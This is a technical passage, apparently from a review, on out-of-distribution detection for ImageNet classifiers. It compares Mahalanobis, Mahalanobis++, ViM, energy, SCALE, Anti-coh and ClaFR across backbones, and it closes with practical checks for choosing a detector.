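Besides noise, near-OOD images can be hard because a network's features lose the difference between two classes, and no statistic computed from those features can recover it. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced the NINCO dataset and broke down detection by class. Its best combination, Mahalanobis on a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, still accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the images of donuts, which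 they confuse with bagels. A ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92% of the seal images as fur seals, so the images do contain the difference.

The dimension argument also underestimates how well Mahalanobis distance detects near-OOD images on some networks. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis reached an AUROC of 79.0% on near-OOD images and energy reached 62.4%, a slightly larger gap than on far-OOD images. Under the same simple model with 768 features, a shift of 6.25 would give an AUROC of only about 54%, and an AUROC of 79% would require a shift of about 45. The near-OOD images in that test must therefore differ from the training images much more than the example image does, at least in the directions that the distance weights heavily.

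### Black images and small features

A completely black image is at least as different from a photograph of a dog as a page of digits is. If training statistics always helped on distant images, they should make the black image easy to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, called OOD unit tests. The sets include black, white and grey images, images of a single colour, and several kinds of noise. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%. Black images matter in practice because a camera can fail or something can cover the lens.

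ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 networks. The table shows the share of images accepted as in-distribution on three of those networks.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | Softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
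| ConvNeXt | Softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |

Softmax rejected all of these synthetic images, but it accepted 60.5% of another synthetic set on the ConvNeXt without pretraining.

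Müller and Hein trace the failures to the size of the features. A uniform image has no edges or patterns, so it often produces small activations throughout the network and features close to zero. They tested the effect of feature size with the SwinV2-B backbone by multiplying the features of NINCO's OOD images by a constant and leaving the ID features unchanged. Mahalanobis rejected every OOD image when the features were doubled, and accepted every one when they were halved or multiplied by zero, which gives all the images the same all-zero feature vector.

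The constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a black image has the features (0.2, 0.2, 0) and zeros in the other 2,045 places, where the class means are also zero. Its squared distance is 4.8² + 0.8², or about 24. ID images average about 2,048, so the detector ranks the black image as more typical than any of them. The black image's energy score is 0.89, compared with 5.02 for the ID image at the class mean, so the energy detector flags it as OOD.

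The black image's distance of 24 is about 32 standard deviations below the ID average. Real images vary in thousands of features at once, so almost none of them has every feature close to its mean. Mahalanobis misses the black image because it flags only distances that are too large. In this example, a second threshold for distances that are too small would catch it.

ViM can fail for a similar reason. If the features and biases are all zero, the residual and the logits are zero too, and with 1,000 classes the energy score is log 1,000, or 6.9. ViM ranks images by the scaled residual minus the energy score, which is −6.9 for the black image and about zero for a typical training image, so it ranks the black image as more familiar. Softmax, by contrast, gives each class a probability of 0.1%, the least confident prediction possible.

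The example does not explain why relative Mahalanobis also failed the unit tests on most real networks. In the example, the black image has a relative distance of 8.0, higher than that of almost any ID image.

The problem also varies greatly between networks. Of the 39 networks Müller and Hein list results for, Mahalanobis failed all 17 tests on five and passed all 17 on four, three of which were ordinary ResNets. This is possibly because ResNet features are never negative, so their averages lie well above zero and an all-zero vector may be far from every class mean. But Mahalanobis also failed every test on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, so the architecture alone does not determine the result.

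These failures come from scores that treat short feature vectors as typical, not from using training data. A detector that compares only the direction of the features with a reference vector for each class failed more than one test on just 7 of the 26 networks in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study.

### Missing familiar features

The argument so far assumes that distant images contain something unusual, but they may mainly lack what is familiar, an idea called the familiarity hypothesis. For example, a network trained on animals and vehicles may respond strongly to fur, eyes and wheels. A picture without any of these would produce weak activations and low logits, so a network-only score could detect it.

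Shin and Kim start from a version of it. On their account, far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the feature directions that are characteristic of the class the network predicts, while near-OOD images activate them almost as ID images do. They designed a signal called PLUS to find the small differences that remain in near-OOD images:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the training features. This is a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions chosen from a large learned set, here at most 32 out of 6,144.
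2. For each class, keep the 16 directions that its training images activate most strongly on average.
3. For a test image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class within those 16 directions, using that class's own covariance matrix.
4. Put this distance and the score of an existing detector on a common scale, and add them with half the weight on the distance.

Using only 16 directions makes it possible to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class from at most 300 images, and it also reduces the noise. In the simple model above, a shift of 6.25 gives an AUROC of about 78% with 16 features, compared with 53% with 2,048.

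Adding PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven backbones. On the three main backbones, adding its signal to Mahalanobis++ raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.4 to 3.5 points, but a version with 16 random directions gave no gain, so the choice of directions mattered. These results support the argument about noise, but they do not show that distant images lack familiar features, because the gains are on near-OOD images.

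The Textures results are evidence against that part of the account. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the PLUS signal alone had an AUROC of about 89% on iNaturalist but only 74% to 78% on Textures. If distant images generally failed to activate the directions of their predicted class, the PLUS signal should detect surface patterns easily too. Shin and Kim conclude that these images differ little from ID images along those directions. The differences that make Textures easy for other detectors must therefore lie mostly elsewhere in the features.

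ViM's residual measures what lies outside the main directions of the training set, but the kind of image on which ViM most outperforms energy varies by network. On ResNet-50, ViM's AUROC was 9.3 points higher than energy's on Textures and 1.2 points lower on iNaturalist, perhaps because the textures contain something unusual, while the plants mostly lack familiar features, an absence the logits already reflect. On ViT-B/16, ViM's AUROC was higher than energy's by 9.7 points on Textures and 16.4 on iNaturalist, which doesn't fit that explanation.

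If OOD images mainly lacked familiar features, their feature vectors should be shorter than usual. Sun and colleagues found this pattern on their ImageNet network. Müller and Hein also found short vectors for synthetic images, but the NINCO photographs often had longer vectors than ImageNet images. Those photographs therefore do not produce weak features overall, although they may still lack particular features.

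The table sets the two explanations against these observations.

| Observation | Unusual directions | Missing familiar features |
|---|---|---|
| ViM does much better than energy on Textures (ResNet-50) | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| Energy does slightly better than ViM on iNaturalist (ResNet-50) | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Softmax rejects black images that Mahalanobis accepts | Does not explain it | Explains it |
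| NINCO photographs often have long feature vectors | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Some distant images get confident predictions | Fits | Fits poorly |

Each explanation can be correct for different images, so an image's distance from the training set does not by itself determine which detector will flag it.

### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem about ReLU networks explains how a classifier can be confident about inputs far from anything in its training set. A ReLU replaces negative activations with zero. As a result, the whole network is linear, apart from a constant, within each of a finite number of regions of input space. Suppose someone multiplies an input by a growing number *t*. Beyond some point, the input stays in one region, and the features and logits follow straight lines:

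*z* = *tu* + *c*

ℓ = *tWu* + (*Wc* + *b*)

If one entry of *Wu* is larger than all the others, the gap between its logit and the rest grows with *t*, and the maximum softmax probability approaches 100%. For example, logits of (2*t*, *t*) give a probability of 73% at *t* = 1 and 99.995% at *t* = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition on the network, this happens for almost every starting input. If the largest entry of *Wu* is positive, the energy score grows without limit, so the input looks increasingly familiar by that measure too.

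Mahalanobis distance succeeds in this situation. If the entries of *Wu* differ, *u* is not zero, so the features keep moving away from every class mean as *t* grows. For large *t*, the squared distance is approximately *t*²*u*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*u*, which eventually exceeds any threshold. Nearest neighbours is not guaranteed to detect these images, because it first rescales every feature vector to length 1. Only the direction of the features then matters, and it approaches the direction of *u*, which may be common in training.

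The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can scale a photograph without limit. Many transformers also rescale activations, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands. The theorem shows that confidence can rise without any evidence for the predicted class, but not that this is why a classifier is confident about a particular image of a house number or texture. It does not conflict with the unit tests, because it describes inputs whose features grow without limit, whereas black images tend to produce small features.

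### What learnability theory guarantees

In other theoretical work, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied when training data is enough to detect OOD inputs at all. They considered a strict definition of "far", which assumes that every possible OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input.

Under this assumption, a detector can simply accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, because none can be that close to an ID example. It rejects ID inputs that are not within τ of any training example, but this error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The detector needs no labels or OOD examples.

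Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no single number of ID examples is enough for every ID distribution with such a gap between ID and OOD inputs. One does exist if all ID inputs also lie within a region of known, limited width. They also proved that if ID and OOD inputs do not overlap but can be arbitrarily close, no detector is guaranteed to learn the difference, however many ID examples it has, so some further assumption is necessary.

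The guarantee for far-OOD inputs does not explain why training statistics help less on near-OOD ones, because the same paper gives a similar guarantee without requiring a fixed gap, if the probability density of either the ID or the OOD inputs changes smoothly enough. The paper also doesn't compare detectors that have training examples with detectors that have only the network. Garov and Chaudhuri leave the connection between their detector and practical ones to future work.

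The guarantee can also require an enormous number of examples. The detector has to cover the ID region with balls of radius τ, and in *d* dimensions, halving the radius can multiply the number of balls by about 2^*d*. Image features probably occupy far fewer than *d* dimensions, but the guarantee does not give the number of examples a real network would need.

An image can also differ greatly from the training images in content without being far from them in features. Dividing each feature in the constructed example by its standard deviation makes all features count equally. Two ID images of the same class are then typically about 64 units apart, and even the closest of a million training images would be nearly 60 units from a new ID image. The black image is only about 46 units from a typical training image, so any radius large enough to accept most new ID images would also accept the black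 image.

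## Checking the network before choosing a detector

Two networks that learned the same ImageNet classes can work best with opposite kinds of detector. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested ten ImageNet backbones on the five OOD datasets of OpenOOD v1.5. On ResNet-50, their new network-only method, Anti-coh, averaged 90.7% AUROC, compared with 66.6% for Mahalanobis. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis did better, averaging 86.8% to Anti-coh's 82.9%. Much of this difference comes from properties of the network that an engineer can check before choosing a detector.

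### How the result changes with the backbone

The table gives average AUROC over the five datasets. CADRef, like Mahalanobis, uses class averages from the training set. SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B are transformers, and MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B1 are small convolutional networks.

| Backbone | Negative features | Anti-coh | Mahalanobis | CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 90.65 | 66.58 | 89.43 |
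| ResNet-101 | no | 90.62 | 72.49 | 89.67 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 87.27 | 51.56 | 86.60 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | yes | 82.52 | 83.44 | 79.35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 86.32 | 87.30 | 88.07 |
| Swin-B | yes | 83.29 | 86.74 | 87.24 |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 85.06 | 87.99 | 87.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 82.92 | 86.77 | 86.24 |
| DeiT3-B | yes | 83.44 | 86.76 | 87.28 |
| BEiTv2-B | yes | 86.00 | 88.67 | 89.47 |

Anti-coh performs best on the three networks whose features are never negative. Mahalanobis beats it by 0.9 to 3.9 points on the other seven. CADRef is close behind Anti-coh on the first three and ahead of it on six of the other seven, so its performance depends less on the network than theirs does.

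These averages mix three far-OOD datasets with two near-OOD ones. Kim and colleagues list results by dataset for Anti-coh but not for Mahalanobis. Shin and Kim ran Mahalanobis on the same datasets, and the energy results in the two papers differ by less than 0.7 points on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so their results can be roughly compared. On ResNet-50, Anti-coh leads Mahalanobis by 22.3 points on far-OOD (96.4% against 74.1%). On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis leads by 3.2 points on far-OOD (92.7% against 89.5%) and by 6.0 on near-OOD (79.0% against 73.0%). On this transformer, training statistics help more on near images than on distant ones, the reverse of the usual pattern on the OpenOOD ResNets.

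Kim and Yoon report results for each dataset, averaged over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B. The next table groups their AUROC figures into near and far datasets and adds Anti-coh's averages on the same three backbones.

| Detector | Training statistics | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | no | 66.8 | 78.1 |
| SCALE | no | 66.5 | 79.3 |
| GEN | no | 77.0 | 89.7 |
| Anti-coh | no | 76.4 | 91.8 |
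| Mahalanobis | yes | 71.2 | 86.2 |
| ViM | yes | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | yes | 78.5 | 93.9 |

Mahalanobis++ leads Anti-coh by about two points on both near-OOD and far-OOD, and GEN does slightly better than Anti-coh on near-OOD. Part of Mahalanobis++'s far-OOD lead may come from differences in the test images. The energy averages in the two papers agree to the second decimal on four datasets, but Kim and Yoon's average is 1.4 points higher on Textures, which could account for about half a point of the far-OOD average.

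The energy score can do worse on distant images than on similar ones. On ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC was 64.4% on NINCO and 65.7% on SSB-hard, which are near-OOD datasets, but only 56.0% on iNaturalist and 49.1% on Textures, which are far-OOD. Maximum softmax probability reached 89.5% on iNaturalist and 72.5% on Textures, so the logits contained useful evidence.

Part of the problem is that the energy score adds a remainder to the largest logit, and this remainder grows as the prediction becomes less certain. On ConvNeXt-B, the largest logit makes up on average 94% of the energy score for ID images and 88% for OOD images. An OOD image whose largest logit is 7% below that of an ID image can therefore have about the same energy. On ResNet-50, the remainder is smaller, and the largest logit also separates ID from OOD images much better, with an average far-OOD AUROC of 88.9%, compared with 73.2% on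 ConvNeXt-B.

### Negative features and SCALE

SCALE divides the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones. This ratio should be higher when activity is more evenly spread, but that works only if no feature is negative. ResNet-50 meets this condition because its final features come after a ReLU. ViT and Swin end with layer normalization, which centres the features around zero, so positive and negative values cancel in the sum.

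Suppose a network has four features and only the largest counts in the denominator. The table compares an image with activity spread over all four features to one with activity concentrated in a single feature.

| Features | Ratio with signed sums | Ratio with absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −2, 2, 4), spread out | 1/4 = 0.25 | 11/4 = 2.75 |
| (0, −1, 1, 9), concentrated | 9/9 = 1.00 | 11/9 = 1.22 |

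The signed ratio is higher for the concentrated image, which is the opposite of what SCALE needs. Kim and colleagues saw the same failure on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, where the signed ratio no longer separated ID from OOD images and was sometimes higher for the OOD ones. On SwinV2-B, SCALE averaged 51.2% AUROC, compared with 72.8% for plain energy.

ASH is affected even more because it removes the lowest features, which on these networks include strongly negative ones that carry a lot of the signal. On ConvNeXt-B, ASH-S had an AUROC of 4.5% on iNaturalist, so in about 95% of pairs the plant photograph got a more ID-like score than the ImageNet photograph. Reversing the score would make it a good detector for those images, but an engineer would need OOD images to discover that.

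Kim and colleagues repair SCALE by using absolute values throughout:

*r*_abs = (sum of all |*zⱼ*|) / (sum of the |*zⱼ*| above their *p*th percentile)

The stated reason is that OOD images tend to have more extreme positive and negative features. If no feature is negative, the formula is the same as SCALE's. LTS, an earlier method, instead sets negative features to zero before computing the ratio, which discards any information they contain.

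The next table compares the two repairs on the seven backbones with negative features, using average AUROC over all five datasets. Scaling makes the energy score almost equal to the largest logit, which removes the harmful remainder. Some of SCALE's gain over energy could come from that alone, so the table includes the largest logit.

| Backbone | Largest logit | SCALE | SCALE, negatives set to zero | SCALE, absolute values |
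|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 72.15 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.12 | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.08 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.80 | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 74.38 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 |
| DeiT3-B | 81.49 | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 |
| BEiTv2-B | 81.51 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 |

On the first five backbones, the repaired SCALE beats the largest logit by 2.9 to 7.7 points, so the ratio itself is useful. On DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B, the largest logit alone does slightly better. This fits the distributions that Kim and colleagues plotted. The repaired ratio was nearly the same for ID and OOD images on BEiTv2-B, and it separated them less clearly than the original ratio on DeiT3-B.

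### Anti-coherence

Anti-coh adds a second correction, based on how far the features agree with the predicted class. Each feature contributes its value times the class's weight to the logit. Some contributions raise the logit and others lower it. Let *C*₊ be the total of the positive contributions and *C*₋ the total size of the negative ones. Without the bias, the logit is *C*₊ − *C*₋. Anti-coherence is the share of the activity that works against the prediction:

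*A* = *C*₋ / (*C*₊ + *C*₋)

The detector subtracts a multiple of it from the repaired ratio, and then scales the features as SCALE does:

*r*_anti = *r*_abs − λ*A*

Here λ is a setting for the strength of the correction, not a detection threshold.

Suppose two images both have a logit of 6 and the same value of *r*_abs. The first has contributions of +7 and −1, so *A* = 1/8 = 0.125. The second has +15 and −9, so *A* = 9/24 = 0.375. With λ = 12, the second image's scaled logit is smaller than the first's by a factor of exp(12 × 0.25), or about 20. With λ = 3, the factor is about 2.

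Kim and colleagues found that OOD images tended to have higher anti-coherence on every backbone they examined. They chose λ and the percentile *p* using validation images that included OOD images, settling on λ = 3 for the two larger ResNets and λ = 12 for Swin-B, SwinV2-B, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B. Since 12 was the largest value they tried, a stronger correction might work better on those four.

The correction raised average AUROC over the repaired SCALE by 1.3 to 5.8 points on the backbones with negative features and by at most 0.6 points on the others. On ViT-B/16, AUROC rose by 1.3 points, but FPR@95 worsened by 2.1 points.

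On all seven backbones with negative features, Anti-coh beat maximum softmax probability on every far-OOD dataset but lost to it on the near-OOD dataset SSB-hard. On EfficientNet-B1, for example, Anti-coh had an AUROC of 62.8% on SSB-hard, compared with 70.7% for softmax. A detector that uses no training statistics can therefore also do better than softmax on distant images and worse on similar ones.

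Anti-coh also had little success on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Its average AUROC was 79.4%, about the same as energy's and below ASH's 80.9%. The paper's tentative explanation is that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for the network to learn good features, but ASH worked better on the same features.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the lack of class statistics may limit how well a network-only method can perform. The comparison with CADRef gives this some support. CADRef also splits the features by sign, but it measures their distance from the class averages, and it leads Anti-coh by about two to four points on six of the seven backbones with negative features. But the two methods differ in other ways, so class averages may not explain the whole gap.

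Much of the earlier gap came from the detector's formula. On ViT-B/16, SCALE trailed Mahalanobis by 18.5 points, while Anti-coh trails it by 3.9 without using any training statistics. The earlier gap is therefore weak evidence of a fixed limit on detectors that don't use training data.

### Feature lengths and Mahalanobis

Mahalanobis also depends on the network. Müller and Hein compared two transformers with extra pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K. SwinV2-B had a higher ImageNet accuracy than ViT-B/16 (87.1% against 84.5%), but with Mahalanobis it also had a higher FPR@95 on NINCO (58.2% against 31.3%).

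They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, nearly all its vectors should have about the same length. The squared length should be close to

‖μ‖² + trace(*V*)

where μ is the class mean and the trace is the sum of the variances of all the features. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with the real ones. The artificial lengths varied little, while the real ones varied widely, both within classes and between them.

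Varying lengths are a problem because the detector uses the same covariance matrix for all classes. Suppose the feature vectors of two equally common classes vary to the same degree in direction, but are about 10 units long in one class and 20 in the other. If the first class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, the second then has a standard deviation of 2. The shared variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which is too large for the first class and too small for the second.

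An image 3 units from its class mean in that direction has a squared distance of 9/2.5 = 3.6 in either class. If each class had its own variance, the squared distance would be 9 in the first class and 2.25 in the second.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and does the same to each test image's feature vector. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The two images are 0.3 and 0.15 units from their class means, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9 and 2.25, and the image farther from its class mean correctly gets the larger distance.

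On SwinV2-B, rescaling reduced FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, which happens to equal the ViT's original figure. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected ID images came from 634 classes before rescaling and 728 after.

For Mahalanobis++, a developer has to rescale the training features before averaging them. A user who receives only the ordinary class means and covariance matrix cannot convert them exactly to the rescaled versions, because those statistics don't include the length of each training vector.

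### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on the same five OOD datasets. Rescaling improved Mahalanobis on 41 of the networks and reduced its average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The table shows average FPR@95 (lower is better) for the near and far groups separately.

| Detector | Training statistics | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | 65.6 | 44.0 |
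| Energy | no | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| GEN | no | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | yes | 69.5 | 35.1 |
| ViM | yes | 62.7 | 28.1 |
| Mahalanobis | yes | 62.5 | 29.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | yes | 52.9 | 23.0 |

Of the five network-only detectors in the study (softmax, the largest logit, energy, GEN and ASH), GEN is the best on both near-OOD and far-OOD. ViM and ordinary Mahalanobis do better than GEN on far-OOD but worse on near-OOD. Mahalanobis++ beats GEN by 7.6 points on near-OOD and 9.3 on far-OOD. On far-OOD, it also has a lower FPR@95 than all five network-only detectors on 41 of the 44 networks. The study did not include SCALE, and Anti-coh did not exist yet.

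Rescaling did not help three of the networks. Two were ViTs trained with "augreg", a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths already varied little. The third was a ResNet-50, on which rescaling lowered near-OOD FPR@95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised far-OOD FPR@95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. On that network, feature length seems to have helped the detector recognise distant images.

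Rescaling also helps with the synthetic images that Mahalanobis often accepts because of their short feature vectors. Across 17 such tests on 39 networks, ordinary Mahalanobis failed 354 times and Mahalanobis++ failed 129 times. The number of networks that passed every test rose from 4 to 19.

The remaining failures are concentrated in certain networks. The versions of ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B without extra pretraining each still failed 15 tests, compared with 16 and 14 before. An engineer should therefore still test Mahalanobis++ on blank and noisy images.

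The improvement from adding Kim and Yoon's variance term to Mahalanobis++ also depends on the backbone. The term raised average AUROC by about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more features than ImageNet has classes, but by only 0.3 points on ViT-B, which has fewer. Adding it therefore makes most sense when the network has more features than classes.

### The same architecture with different training

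The architecture alone does not determine which detector will work. The table compares three ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, by average FPR@95 over the five OpenOOD datasets. The first column comes from Kim and colleagues and the other two from Müller and Hein. The second network was trained with the newer training recipe from torchvision, a widely used library of trained models, and the third with a contrastive loss.

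| Detector | Standard weights | Newer recipe | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68.6 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 95.9 | 47.3 |
| ReAct | 50.7 | 99.4 | 42.1 |
| ASH | 40.2 | 80.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.8 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 49.5 | 95.5 |

Kim and colleagues do not say which torchvision weights they used, but they probably used the same standard weights as OpenOOD, because their near-OOD AUROC for softmax is almost the same (76.1% versus 76.0%). The settings of ReAct and ASH may differ between the two papers. But Energy is clearly better than Mahalanobis on the first and third networks and far worse on the second, even though Mahalanobis and Energy at its usual temperature have no settings to tune.

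A change in fine-tuning can make a detector much less reliable. Müller and Hein tested a second ViT-B/16 that someone had fine-tuned from an augreg checkpoint with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It was slightly more accurate than the first (85.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR@95 with Mahalanobis on NINCO was 69.8% instead of 31.3%. Its feature lengths also varied much more, and rescaling the features lowered the FPR@95 to 45.9%.

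Krumpl and colleagues studied the effect of training more systematically. They collected 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet and none designed for OOD detection, and ran 21 detectors on each. Besides a baseline with the original training and one network with random spatial filters, the networks came from four groups:

- adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network
- data augmentation, which changes or combines the training images
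- contrastive learning, followed by training of the last layer with labels
- improved recipes, which combine several techniques to raise accuracy

The eight OOD test sets were the five from OpenOOD, two collections of small grey images (handwritten digits and clothing), and the synthetic images from the NINCO paper. Every network had the same architecture, so differences in size or design could not explain the results.

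Accuracy is not a useful predictor of which of two modern networks will detect OOD images better, despite the common belief that more accurate classifiers do. Among networks more accurate than the baseline (76.2%), the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08. Up to the baseline's accuracy, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in that range had adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and compresses the gaps between logits, so the rise may reflect that one technique.

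SCALE and ReAct got clearly worse on the more accurate networks. GEN hardly changed, and neither did GRAM, which uses statistics from shallow and deep layers. KL matching, which compares the class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, did not decline at all. Nearest neighbours and fDBD, which scores an image by the distance from its features to the classifier's decision boundaries, changed only modestly over the lower range of accuracy.

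Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques and torchvision's newer recipe compress the features, leave more of them near zero, and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. Detectors that rely on the logits or on a particular pattern of activations tend to be affected most, while those that use distances or other statistics of the features are steadier.

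But a detector's performance doesn't depend only on whether it uses training statistics. GEN stayed steady using only the network, while ReAct declined even though it takes a ceiling from the training data. SCALE needs the large features to behave as they do in an ordinary ResNet, so a recipe that changes the features can remove its advantage even if none of them is negative.

### Three checks to run

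The sign of the features is the easiest property to check. An engineer can pass a few images through the network and look for negative values in the input to the last layer. Even slightly negative values matter, since SCALE's average AUROC was only 50.8% on EfficientNet-B1, a network whose activation function never goes far below zero. If any features are negative, the original versions of SCALE and ASH are poor choices, and Anti-coh or GEN is a better network-only option. If none are, SCALE is a reasonable candidate, depending on the training recipe.

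The spread of feature lengths matters when the engineer has training statistics and is considering Mahalanobis. The engineer can check this by measuring the lengths of feature vectors from several in-distribution classes and comparing their spread with that of vectors sampled from the fitted Gaussians. If the real lengths vary much more than the sampled ones, that is a reason to use Mahalanobis++.

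Another check is how much the class variances deviate from the shared variance. Müller and Hein measured an average squared relative deviation of 0.05 for the augreg ViT, which rescaling did not help, and between 0.12 and 0.26 for ten other networks, all of which it helped. These figures are a rough guide, since no tested network fell between 0.05 and 0.12.

A further test needs no OOD images. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an all-zero feature vector to the nearest class mean is

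minⱼ μⱼᵀ*V*⁻¹μⱼ

If the distance from the all-zero feature vector to the nearest class mean is below the detector's rejection threshold, the detector will accept an image whose features are all zero, and probably others whose features are close to zero. This was the case for SwinV2-B. The check requires only the stored class means, the covariance matrix and the threshold.

The training recipe is usually in the documentation that comes with the weights. MixUp, CutMix and the label "V2" or "tv2" on torchvision weights are warning signs that energy, ReAct and SCALE may work poorly. If the documentation is missing, a ResNet-50's accuracy can suggest which recipe was used. The original recipe reaches about 76% on ImageNet, and the network with the newer torchvision recipe reached 80.9%. On that newer network, Mahalanobis accepted 32.2% of far-OOD images at the usual threshold and ViM accepted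 32.4%. Among the network-only detectors, GEN accepted 55.2% and energy accepted 96.5%.

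## What can stand in for missing training data

A user who lacks the training set can ask the developer for saved statistics, which take up only 8 to 25 megabytes for ViM and Mahalanobis. If the developer has none, the user may be able to partly replace them with the last layer's weights, the averages inside batch-normalization layers, a small sample of in-distribution images, or the names of the classes. Each recovers a different part of the missing statistics, and researchers have compared only some of them with detectors that had the real data.

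### The gap to close

How much a substitute can add depends on the network-only score the user starts with. Liu and colleagues ran many detectors on six ImageNet classifiers in the supplement to *GEN*. The table shows average AUROC on three far-OOD datasets.

| Score | Training data | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | no | 86.9 | 83.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy with ReAct, ceiling from the test image | no | 87.0 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
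| GEN | no | 93.3 | 89.8 | 86.2 |
| ViM | yes | 93.5 | 91.9 | 93.4 |

Switching from energy to GEN closes 97% of the gap to ViM on iNaturalist, 75% on OpenImage-O and 44% on Textures. A substitute for training data could therefore help most on images like those in Textures. The version of ReAct in the second row closes only 2% to 4% of the gap.

### The last layer's weights

ClaFR uses the weight matrix to guess where the training features lie. ViM finds that region by analysing the training features themselves. ClaFR assumes instead that familiar images produce features along the directions that affect the logits most, because training shaped the features and the last layer together. Wang and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

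1. Take the singular value decomposition of the weight matrix, *W* = *A*Σ*Q*ᵀ. The columns of *Q* are directions in feature space, all at right angles to one another. The singular values in Σ show how strongly the logits respond to each direction.
2. Keep the first *m* columns, *Q*ₘ, choosing *m* so that their singular values add up to about 90% of the total.
3. Divide the test image's features by their length to get *ẑ*.
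4. Use the length of the projection as the score: *S*(*x*) = ‖*Q*ₘᵀ*ẑ*‖.

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score means that much of the feature vector lies outside the chosen directions. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at most 1,000 singular values are above zero, so ClaFR always leaves out the 1,048 or more directions that have no effect on the logits.

In the constructed network with three features, the logits are the first two features, so ClaFR keeps those two directions and drops the third. The ID image (5, 1, 0) scores 1. The far-OOD image (5, 1, 4) has the same logits but scores only 0.79, so ClaFR detects it without any training data. The near-OOD image (3, 2.5, 0) and the black image (0.2, 0.2, 0) lie entirely within the first two directions, so both score 1 and ClaFR cannot distinguish them from the ID image.

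ClaFR works here because the third feature was close to zero in training, which we can't confirm from the weights alone. The weights suggest which directions the features use, but they don't contain the class means or a measure of how far the features normally spread.

Wang and colleagues describe the projection length as another form of the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the subspace. The squared error equals ‖*z*‖² minus the squared projection length, so the two measures rank images identically only if all feature vectors have the same length. If one image has a projection of length 3 and an error of 1, and another has a projection of length 6 and an error of 4, projection length ranks the second as more ID-like, but reconstruction error ranks the first higher. After step 3 rescales the feature vectors to length 1, the projections are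 0.95 and 0.83, and both measures rank the first image higher. The published algorithm rescales the features at the start but prints the unscaled vector in its score formula, so implementations should use the rescaled one.

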